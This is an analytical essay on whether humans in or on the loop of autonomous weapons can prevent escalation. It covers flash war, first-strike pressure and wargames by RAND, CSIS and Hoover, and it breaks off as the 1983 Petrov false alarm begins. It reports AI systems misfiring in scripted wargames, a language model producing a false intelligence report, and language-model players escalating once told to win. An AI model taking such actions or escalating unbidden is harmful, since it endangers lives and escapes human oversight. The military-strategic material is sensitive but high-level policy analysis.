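# Human judgement about escalation in autonomous weapons decisions

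## What human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop mean, and what is in dispute

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human decisions once someone has activated it. Navies and air defence units have operated such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to deal with. Designers are now building the same capability into drones, air-to-air missiles and uncrewed aircraft, which makes the old question of where a person belongs in the weapon's decisions more pressing.

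One argument for keeping a person involved in autonomous weapons decisions concerns escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Proponents argue that a person can recognize that shooting down a particular aircraft on a particular day may widen a war, while a machine may not. Critics reply that people are too slow to do this, trust the machine too readily, or make too many mistakes of their own. Much of the dispute is about what the person can actually do when an attack is imminent, which the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop" often obscure.

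### Selecting and engaging

A weapon is autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets. Selecting a target means choosing a particular object to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. If a pilot picks out an enemy radar and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is not autonomous, even though it steers itself and nobody can call it back, because the pilot selected the target. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) gives these examples of weapons that can select and engage targets under certain conditions: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships, the Army's Patriot missile batteries, and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

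A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it, but not if it must wait for approval to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring approval of each attack, treats weapons under an operator's supervision as one kind of autonomous weapon. Strictly, then, a weapon with a human in the loop isn't operating as an autonomous weapon, and anyone who wants a human in the loop of every autonomous weapon is asking militaries not to use the weapons' autonomy.

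Decision-support systems sort information or recommend targets and actions to a person, but unlike autonomous weapons, they do not attack. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer may fire on nothing more than the software's recommendation. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, discussed both kinds of system with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Schneider's summary of the conversation ranks generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones.

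### One ship, three arrangements

Suppose two states are in a crisis, and a warship from one of them is patrolling a strait that airliners also cross. The ship's radar picks up an aircraft that is descending towards the ship and not answering radio calls. It could be a fighter beginning an attack, a patrol plane sent to harass the ship, or an airliner with a broken radio. The air defence software classifies it as hostile.

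With a human in the loop, a ship's software tracks an aircraft and calculates how to hit it, but the ship does not fire until an officer approves the shot. She can try another radio frequency, ask whether the captain has heard from headquarters, or wait, and the ship will not fire in the meantime.

With a human on the loop, the officer has already put the system into an automatic mode. She can make all the same checks, but the software will fire the missile when the aircraft comes within a certain range unless she stops it from her console.

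When humans are out of the loop, nobody aboard the ship can approve or stop the shot. The whole engagement may take less time than a person needs to read the screen, or the missile may already be in the air, searching for a target on its own with no link back to the ship. People can influence the shot only beforehand. The captain chose to switch the mode on and may have set limits on the range at which the system fires, the sector it covers, the hours it runs, and the number of shots.

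With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if an officer approves, so if she freezes, she may lose the ship to a real attack. With a human on the loop, it fires unless she stops it, and freezing may kill an airliner full of passengers.

A single weapon can move between these arrangements. A person normally controls the Phalanx directly, but when more threats are coming in than a person can track, the operator can switch on a mode in which the gun engages them by itself (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The loop labels therefore describe how a weapon is being used on a given occasion.

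Writers also disagree about where "on the loop" ends and "out of the loop" begins. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places the Phalanx among out-of-the-loop weapons because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's, and it treats the difference between the two labels as a matter of degree. That seems right, though incomplete. A useful test is whether the person can stop the particular attack in the time available. If nobody can reach the off switch before the gun fires, the crew is out of the loop for that shot, even if the same switch keeps them on the loop for a slower one.

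### Necessary or merely able to correct

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by what a process does when nobody outside it steps in. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. They call the first role constitutive and the second corrective, and compare them to a gate and a switch.

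An older engineering scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves. At level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, so a lack of response no longer stops it. The two levels are one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them.

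Under their definitions, an officer who watches the aircraft, agrees with the machine and leaves the control alone is on the loop. She has made no causal difference to that shot, but she still matters because she would have stopped a bad one. If the missile cannot launch until she presses "confirm", she is in the loop, even if pressing it is routine.

Having a human "in the loop" need not mean more scrutiny. The definition requires only that the officer's act be necessary, so someone who approves every recommendation as it appears, without checking any of them, is still fully in the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a real power to intervene may give better protection than an approver who rubber-stamps. Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee that the decision will be correct. On 3 July 1988 the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* authorised the shot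 that brought down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The study *Meaning-less Human Control* includes the case in its chapter on the human operator's role in air defence.

This does not show that supervision is better in general. Baum and Laux also warn that a supervisor has to stay alert to a process she isn't actively running, which is tiring and gives her little practice. Their conceptual paper shows that an arrangement's label does not determine its quality, but it leaves the comparison between real crews to experiment.

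### What the loop metaphor hides

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people should stop using the loop metaphor because it confuses two kinds of loop. A friend who keeps you "in the loop" keeps you informed and expects nothing from you. An engineer's control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and someone in it changes what happens. When a supplier promises a human in the loop, the listener assumes the human has control, but the human may have only information. On the warship, a junior officer who can see every track on the display but can't stop anything is in the loop only in the sense of being informed.

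Wilson and colleagues write mainly about civilian decision software, where they argue that no real loop exists. That argument applies only weakly to a radar joined to a missile launcher, which is much closer to a loop in the original engineering sense. Their point about confusing seeing with controlling still applies fully to such weapons.

Horowitz dislikes the metaphor for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks it implies continuous supervision of each weapon, which many ordinary guided missiles have never had, and leads officials to believe in prohibitions that US policy does not contain. He also points out that people can confuse two loops, the operational loop of a commander who authorises a mission and the tactical loop of an operator who approves a shot. He would talk of human judgement and accountability instead. But a commander can be accountable for a mission and still have no way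 to stop a missile that is about to hit the wrong aircraft, and that missile is what matters for escalation. The loop terms remain usable so long as whoever uses them specifies the decision and what happens if the person does nothing.

"Human-machine teaming" is an even looser term. It means dividing a task between people and machines so that each does the part it does better. On the ship, the software might follow forty radar contacts while the officer considers that the other government agreed to talks this morning. Teaming is compatible with either approval or supervision, since it concerns who does which part of the thinking. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with the losses in decision tasks. The combination fell short of the better one when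 the AI alone outperformed people, and surpassed it when the AI did not. The studies were not about weapons, but they suggest that adding the officer helps only if she is better than the software at the judgement she is asked to make.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation can happen in three ways. It is deliberate when a side knowingly crosses a line. In 1917, for example, Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to starve Britain of supplies and accepting that the United States might join the war, which it did.

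The other two kinds of escalation are unintended. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies the distinction between them to autonomous weapons. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950, UN forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war. Accidental escalation follows from an act nobody intended. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

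A single missile from the warship could be any of the three kinds of escalation. The captain may shoot down a patrol plane to intensify the conflict. He may shoot it down believing that any navy would do the same, then discover that the other government regards it as an act of war. Or the system may mistake an airliner for a fighter. A person's judgement plays a different role in each case. In the first, the captain wants to escalate, so no approval step will stop him. Avoiding the second requires someone to understand how the adversary will interpret the act. Avoiding the third requires someone to notice that the system is wrong, which takes evidence more than political insight.

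### The argument and where the objections land

The case for human judgement can now go into steps.

1. Some attacks that an autonomous weapon could carry out have escalatory consequences.
2. People can foresee some of these consequences that a machine would miss.
3. A person in or on the loop will have the time, the information and the independence to act on that foresight.
4. So putting a person in or on the loop will prevent some escalation.

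Few people deny premise 1, though it's easy to overstate. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but notes that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The premise requires only that incidents can escalate a crisis. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, a US research institute, reported a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single exploratory game shows that this is possible but is little evidence of how often it would happen.

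Premise 2 is close to trivial for the weapons of the 1980s, because a gun that follows fixed rules about incoming threats cannot take account of talks held that morning. For newer AI, it is an empirical claim. RAND judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation, and Sacks argues that systems built for speed and for seizing openings will escalate where a person would hold back. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* goes further and reserves the assessment of proportionality and collateral risk for human reasoning alone, but this is more an assertion than a finding. RAND's forecast is also six years old, and the machines have changed a great deal since.

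The reliability objection to premise 2 is that people are poor judges under fire and machines may do better. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robot soldiers in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Such steadiness matters for carrying out an attack well but hardly helps in predicting how another government will react to it. The objection is stronger against the step from the premises to the conclusion, because people who prevent some escalation may cause more through other mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's own list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction. Anyone who claims that having a person involved lowers the overall risk has to count both the escalation people prevent and the escalation they cause.

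The speed objection is that premise 3 may fail because the person has too little time for foresight to help, perhaps only seconds or minutes before the decision no longer matters. The bias objection also challenges premise 3. Even with enough time, the person may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as dependent on what overseers can know, what they can affect, whether they can stay focused on the task and what motivates them. An officer at the right control can still fall short on any of these. The remedies also conflict, because the obvious way to save her time is to have software summarise the situation, and her judgement then depends on the software's.

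Sacks describes a case that none of the three objections covers. A state blockades a coast with autonomous weapons programmed to fire on any foreign vessel that crosses a fixed line. If the weapons are predictable and the other side knows it, he argues, the arrangement is relatively stable because no commander's nerves or temper can affect the outcome. Removing human discretion here removes a source of uncertainty and may ease tensions. Both conditions are hard to meet, though. If the weapons are unreliable or the warning does not get through, at least one side has to guess what the weapons will do.

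Even if the objections from speed and bias both succeed, they do not refute premises 1 and 2. A captain who knows that airliners cross the strait at noon may have no time to act on that knowledge at noon, but he can use it at breakfast to narrow the sector in which the system may fire. Baum and Laux count such limits as a form of corrective control that shapes what the system may do but does not allow intervention in an individual shot. If the other government agrees to talks at eleven, the limits will not reflect that unless somebody changes them.

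## Which weapon decisions can escalate a conflict

A captain who sets limits on where an autonomous weapon may fire needs to know which attacks could escalate the conflict. Most attacks in a war do not escalate it. If two navies have been sinking each other's frigates for a month, sinking one more changes little, whether an officer or a program chose the target. Other attacks can escalate a war in several ways, and a person at the trigger can interrupt some of these but has no influence over others.

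### Hitting the wrong target

An autonomous weapon may attack someone who has no part in the conflict. If its software misclassifies a radar contact and the weapon fires, a neutral government may have to tell its public how it will respond to the deaths. This is accidental escalation, and how far it goes depends more on who was hit than on the technical error. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Britain was an ally and stayed in the war. If the aircraft had been an Iranian one that had strayed over the border, the same mistake could have caused a second crisis for the United States.

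The news feature *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which set off a diplomatic crisis even though relations were fairly friendly and China's forces were much smaller than they are now. It suggests that a similar accident might start a war today. Nobody can test that claim, but the example illustrates that the state of relations at the time matters as much as the number of casualties.

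The mistake can also happen long before anyone decides to use a weapon. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays an example from CNN. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The model was a decision-support system, and people supervised it throughout. An officer asked to approve the interception would have read the same false report, so a final approval step would have helped only if the officer had some reason to doubt the report.

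### Hitting the right target

An attack can also go as planned and still escalate a conflict, because the attacker overlooked something the other side cared about. This is inadvertent escalation, and the thing overlooked is often nuclear. For example, China has missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a weapon sent to destroy missile launchers could identify one correctly and destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent. Horowitz (2026) raises the same problem for command systems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*: if a country runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same network, a conventional attack on that network also puts the nuclear forces at risk.

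Even when striking a target would not in itself escalate a conflict, the way the weapon reaches it can. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* quotes Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, who imagines the United States launching a conventionally armed long-range missile at a target in China. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is militarily efficient, but it cuts the time Chinese officers have to work out whether they are under nuclear attack from minutes to seconds. A list of forbidden targets would not prevent this, since the target is the same.

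### Flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares autonomous weapons with the trading programs behind the "flash crash" of 2010. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes as the programs responded to one another's sales, then recovered in less than an hour. In a "flash war", the military equivalent, two sides' autonomous systems would respond to each other faster than people can follow, and the exchange would grow into a conflict neither government chose. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer had made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), about swarms of armed drones that monitor each other at close range during a crisis. A swarm that delays its response until an attack is confirmed may not survive at that range, so its designers have a reason to make it respond to the first sign of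 attack, even though that sign could be a glint of sunlight.

In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering the same book about flies at absurdly high prices. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or roughly 1.27, and it climbed to more than 23 million dollars before anyone intervened. Each rule makes sense alone, and the first even pulls the price down. But an exchange like this grows whenever the product of the two multipliers is above one, and dies away when it is below one.

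A navy that programs its ships to answer each attack with slightly less force than they received can still end up in a growing exchange if the other navy's ships answer with sufficiently more force than they received. It can't discover this by testing its own system, because the outcome also depends on the adversary's software. This seems to me the strongest part of the flash war argument, and it doesn't require either system to malfunction.

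During the stock market crash, an exchange in Chicago automatically halted trading in one key contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The halt applied to both buyers and sellers. Scharre points out that two countries at war have no equivalent authority above them to halt both sides. A supervisor on the loop can switch off only her own side's weapons, possibly while the other side's are still firing.

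There are reasons to doubt that an exchange of fire between two autonomous forces would become a war. Experienced officials who played crisis games for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought that software trained on past events would treat war as rare and so would not be quick to conclude that one had begun. That may hold for a warning system that estimates probabilities, but a defensive weapon can return fire without predicting a war. A better reason for doubt is that ships run out of missiles, so the shooting slackens after a few minutes and the two governments have to decide what to do about their losses. The likelier danger is a very bad incident that leaders must then contain. Even that prediction rests on analogy, because no two autonomous forces have yet fought such an exchange.

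### The pressure to strike first

Faster fighting can raise the risk of escalation before any weapon is fired. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examined how faster fighting and weaker human control might make a crisis less stable, and in his 2026 article he extends this concern to nuclear planning. A country that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may fear that its leaders will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could tempt it to plan on launching as soon as it detects an attack, or to give lower-level commanders launch authority in advance.

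Thomas Schelling described the underlying logic in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In a simplified version, a government believes with probability *p* that the other side is about to attack. Striking first prevents losses of *S* if the government is right and causes losses of *W*, from an unnecessary war, if it is wrong. Striking first is the better choice when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W*/(*S* + *W*). If *W* is nine times *S*, the government has to be more than 90 per cent sure. If weapons become so fast that the first strike settles most of the fighting, *S* might rise to equal *W*, and then anything over 50 per cent is enough. Each government knows the other can make the same calculation, which raises *p* for both.

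People make this decision, so keeping a person in the loop for each weapon does nothing to prevent it. Doing so could even add to the pressure if one side believes its approval steps make it slower than a rival without them.

### A malfunction or an order

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq said that its pilot had made a mistake. The United States, which was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq war, accepted the explanation, and the incident did not escalate. A government that attacks by accident depends on the victim believing its explanation. Autonomous weapons may make that harder, because there is no pilot to question and the evidence is in software that the owner will not want to show to an enemy.

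In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the rogue AI itself. A missile is easier to trace to its owner than a cyberattack, but tracing it to a ship doesn't show whether anyone on board meant to fire it.

A wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution put American policy staff in the role of Chinese military leaders who had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated their fleet's defences and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. The players switched it on but required their own final order before it fired. It malfunctioned and fired on an American ship without that order, killing a number of people aboard, and American politicians demanded retaliation. The designers scripted the malfunction, so the game is not evidence that such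 failures are likely. It does show that an approval step can fail, and that an adversary who has just lost sailors cannot tell that the step existed.

States may also make the problem worse by automating weapons to make their threats more credible. Horowitz (2019) imagined an automated blockade like the one Sacks describes, but around Cuba in 1962, where it might have made President Kennedy's threat harder to doubt. For *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed British members of parliament and members of the public, asking them to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. But if a government has insisted that its weapons will fire without further orders, other states are unlikely to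 believe it when it says that an attack on the wrong ship was caused by a fault.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

Several of these mechanisms appear together in a game that RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of the game later that year. It was set in a future East Asia where China, on one side, and the United States, Japan and South Korea, on the other, had all fielded many autonomous systems.

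China left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but kept crews aboard many of its ships and submarines. The Americans and Japanese did the opposite, keeping people in charge of decisions and putting mostly uncrewed machines at the front.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China watched without taking action.

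The AI made China's next move, sending a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which took losses and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, although the American players said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

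The turning points in the Sasakawa account are misunderstandings about what an act meant, with little sign of the speed that RAND blamed for inadvertent escalation. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that software had designed. China may have thought that destroying machines with nobody aboard was a low-risk way to apply pressure, but the allies viewed those losses differently. The side with people making the decisions was also the first to kill anyone, while the one clear case of ships switching to full autonomy during the crisis provoked no response.

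RAND's own explanation is that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, because people can pause and nobody dies when a machine sinks. It considered the worst combination to be machines deciding while people are exposed. In the game, however, the more cautious arrangement left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

RAND's researchers warned that machines will probably be poor at understanding signals of de-escalation. They listed this among the implications they drew for deterrence, separately from what they observed in play. No move in the game depended on a machine missing an offer to stop. The warning may well be right, but it is expert judgement, and the game provides little evidence for it.

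A single game like RAND's could prove little, even if every move had supported its conclusion. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that people play many times in order to draw inferences. RAND's was exploratory. By the usual statistical standard, one play that escalates rules out only the claim that fewer than about one play in twenty would. RAND also had no comparison game with the same crisis and players but ordinary crewed forces, so nobody can tell whether the autonomous systems affected escalation. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) complains that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables. In its contributors' own games, which language models played, escalation rose sharply once one side was given an explicit goal of winning the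 dispute.

### What the CSIS games compared

In early 2023, CSIS recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security and randomly assigned them to two groups. In the crisis described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, everyone played Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty commitment to the small Orange State, which had a maritime dispute with Green's nuclear rival, Purple State. Purple followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did, from a standoff to a limited missile strike that killed four of Green's military advisers, and then to conventional attacks across the region, including on Green's early-warning radars. The only difference between the groups was that one had intelligence on how capable Purple's AI was.

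Knowing what Purple's AI could do made no statistically significant difference for the most part. Both groups mixed diplomacy and economic pressure with military moves, and they gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. There were hints of a difference in the first round, when players who knew about the AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times for the others. The only significant difference came in the last round, when players who did not know what the AI could do retaliated harder with conventional weapons because they thought a strong response would make Purple stop.

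CSIS took the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design doesn't support that conclusion. Purple had AI in both groups, so the games could test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI leads to escalation, but not whether the AI itself does. With 29 players, the games could also easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The statistically significant result may be a false positive, because CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

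No autonomous weapon fired in these games without a person's decision, so the games did not test flash war. They bear more directly on the bookseller problem, where a navy cannot know what its own rules will lead to without knowing its rival's. Players who did not know their rival's rules tried to learn them by probing, and CSIS suggests that such probing could itself cause inadvertent escalation.

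### Empty aircraft and nuclear submarines

Much of the escalation in RAND's game began with attacks on uncrewed machines. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested how much the presence of a crew matters. National security professionals played through similar crises in which an adversary shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. They responded less forcefully to the loss of the drone.

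States have sometimes responded with restraint to the loss of a drone. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than 100 million dollars. President Trump approved strikes in retaliation and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Replacing crews with machines may not prevent escalation, because a state that expects a mild response has less reason not to attack. In RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft quite freely, and the losses added up until the allies sank a submarine. Both results can be true if uncrewed forces make escalatory steps smaller but more frequent. Lin-Greenberg's drones also had remote pilots and were the targets of the attack, so his result covers how a country reacts to losing a drone, but not how it reacts to learning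 that a machine chose to fire.

In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that whether AI destabilises relations between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on their second-strike capabilities, the forces with which a country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts those forces has little reason to automate anything dangerous, but one that doubts them may accept an unreliable system to gain speed. Horowitz mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. AI can also create that doubt, for example if networks of sensors and drones begin to track missile submarines. Horowitz thinks this would be hard because the sea limits communication and small underwater vehicles have little power, but he says the evidence to settle the matter does not yet exist.

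His argument makes these mechanisms seem less dangerous but doesn't rule them out. Secure nuclear forces give both sides a strong reason to stop a naval clash before it becomes a nuclear war, but a great many people can die before it stops. Strategists have also long worried that such forces make countries more willing to risk small wars, an idea they call the stability–instability paradox. The most useful lesson for someone choosing which weapon decisions need attention is that an object's importance may have little to do with its size or crew. A cheap sonar drone guarding the waters where a country hides its missile submarines could matter more to that country than a destroyer.

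### A short screening procedure

Four questions will sort most decisions.

1. Whose asset is the target? An enemy's, an ally's and a neutral's call for different answers, and so does an enemy's asset that belongs to its nuclear forces.
2. Can anyone reverse the act? Jamming a drone or seizing a boat leaves something to give back.
3. Does it cross a known threshold, such as the first deaths, the first attack on home territory, or a line that the other government has announced?
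4. Could the adversary misread it, either as more than it was or as an order when it was a fault?

A person should judge whether a decision could escalate the conflict if the act is irreversible and either of the last two answers is yes. Whether there is time for that judgement is a separate question. The answers should also take into account which targets the weapon can tell apart. If it sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles, then allowing it to shoot at missiles also allows it to shoot at some aircraft.

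Intercepting a missile that is about to hit a ship usually carries little risk of escalation. The attacker has already given up the missile, and destroying it is irreversible but kills nobody. Few governments would mistake the interception for anything except self-defence. The operator mainly has to judge whether the object really is a missile. In 2003 a US Patriot battery misidentified an RAF Tornado as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The risk of escalation is higher if the missile is not heading towards anyone. In 2023 North Korea announced that it would treat the shooting down of one of its test missiles as a declaration of war, so intercepting a test is a political decision even though the operator uses the same weapon in the same way.

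Outside a war that is already under way, firing on a crewed aircraft risks escalation by nearly every criterion. The deaths are permanent and may be the first of the conflict, the other government will ask whether the shot was policy, and the aircraft may belong to someone other than the presumed adversary. The result is not always war. After Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in 2015, Russia imposed sanctions and moved advanced air defences into Syria, and the two countries later reconciled. But no one could have been sure of that outcome when the missile was fired.

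Sinking an uncrewed vessel is the hardest of these decisions to judge. Lin-Greenberg's result suggests that the other side would respond mildly, but RAND's game suggests that such restraint can end. The thresholds for escalation are unclear because the rules for uncrewed vessels are unclear. Breaking Defense reported on a CNAS wargame which found that existing agreements either require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, or cover only ships and aircraft with crews. There is often a reversible alternative, such as seizing the vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later after diplomatic protests, which would have been impossible if the ship had sunk it. Sinking an uncrewed vessel therefore belongs on the list for human judgement when the vessel might have people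 aboard, when it might be guarding nuclear forces, or when its loss would add to a series that the other side is counting.

Screening each shot separately will miss the risk of flash war and the pressure to strike first, because both arise from how whole forces are set up. The same questions therefore apply when a commander switches a system to automatic. That decision is reversible, which makes it less risky, and in RAND's game the Chinese players did not react to it. Another government might read it as preparation for an attack, particularly if it does not know what the system does once it is on.

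## What a person can weigh that a machine may miss

Reserving a decision for a person makes sense only if the person contributes something the software lacks. Advocates of human judgement make four claims about what that is, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that people infer intent from political context. An officer who knows that the other navy has flown past every visiting ship this year, and that its government faces an election on Sunday, may interpret an approaching plane as a show for voters. Another is that people doubt their instruments when a reading makes no sense. If the display shows an airliner flying at three times the speed of sound, most officers will suspect an error. People also care about outcomes outside their stated objective. A program built to protect the ship gives no weight to strangers aboard a plane or to peace talks unless a programmer included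 them, but an officer may hesitate over either without being told to.

The remaining claim is that a person's decision to hold fire can signal restraint to the other side. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, an Iranian general announced that a crewed American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that his forces had chosen not to fire at it. President Trump publicly called the decision wise and said he appreciated it. Holding fire signaled restraint because both sides believed that somebody could have fired and had decided not to. If a program had held fire, the Americans could have concluded only that its rules spared such planes or that it had missed this one. The advantage is limited, since a government could also signal restraint by announcing that it had programmed its weapons to spare crewed aircraft.

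Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends the claim about intent despite having once misjudged a target himself. In 2009 he was leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in the same spot. He authorised his men to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks that AI which flagged contradictions might have helped him, but that it takes a person to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. He also concedes that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean and at high altitude, where there is less clutter to confuse the sensors. However, many escalatory decisions arise in those places, and being able to identify a patrol plane more easily doesn't help a machine work out why it is there.

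### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) distinguish prediction from judgement, which people tend to lump together as "deciding". Prediction is filling in missing information from the data at hand, which includes classifying an object already on the screen as well as forecasting what will happen next. Judgement is deciding what matters, and how much. On the warship, estimating that a contact is 85 per cent likely to be an attacker is prediction, while deciding how many innocent lives the captain may risk to save his ship is judgement.

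As with the decision to strike first, how sure the captain has to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If shooting down somebody innocent is four times as bad as failing to shoot at a real attacker, he should fire only when he is more than 80 per cent sure that the contact is attacking. Suppose the two governments then open talks, and killing innocent people would wreck them, which makes that mistake nine times as bad. The threshold rises to 90 per cent. If he is 85 per cent sure, he should fire before the talks open but hold fire once they have, even though the radar picture is the same. A better radar would improve his estimate of what the contact is, but he would still have to judge how much the talks are worth.

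Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as prediction gets easier, judgement becomes more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Suppose a captain can fire at an approaching aircraft or turn away, which scores 0. Shooting down an attacker scores 10. Shooting down a patrol plane scores 2 if the other side backs off and −6 if it retaliates, and he would have to think hard to judge which it will do. Half of the aircraft that approach him are attackers. If his radar can't tell attackers from patrol planes, firing scores an average of 6 if the other side would back off and 2 if it would retaliate. Both are better than turning away, so he fires whatever he concludes about retaliation. If the radar can tell them apart, he still fires at attackers, but his judgement about retaliation now determines whether he fires at patrol planes.

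This argument has limits. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which sets out the formal model behind it, found that prediction and judgement support each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult, and that in complex environments a lot depends on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that it sometimes does. If somebody can specify in advance what to do in each situation, as a captain does when setting limits in the morning, one act of judgement can cover thousands of cases without anybody present. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and the values are hard to pin down, as in strategy and command. They expect trouble where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine will then pursue the goal against the wrong target with high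 confidence.

The argument shows that good judgement matters more when machines predict well, but not that the officer on watch has it. It also doesn't show that the judgement must be made at the moment of firing, unless the relevant values change too fast, or in too many ways, for anyone to write them down beforehand. Escalation is plausibly such a case, because what an act means to a rival can change within a day.

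### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when a siren sounded and the display showed a missile launch from the United States. It soon showed five. The likely cause, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), was sunlight reflecting off high clouds into a satellite's infrared sensors.

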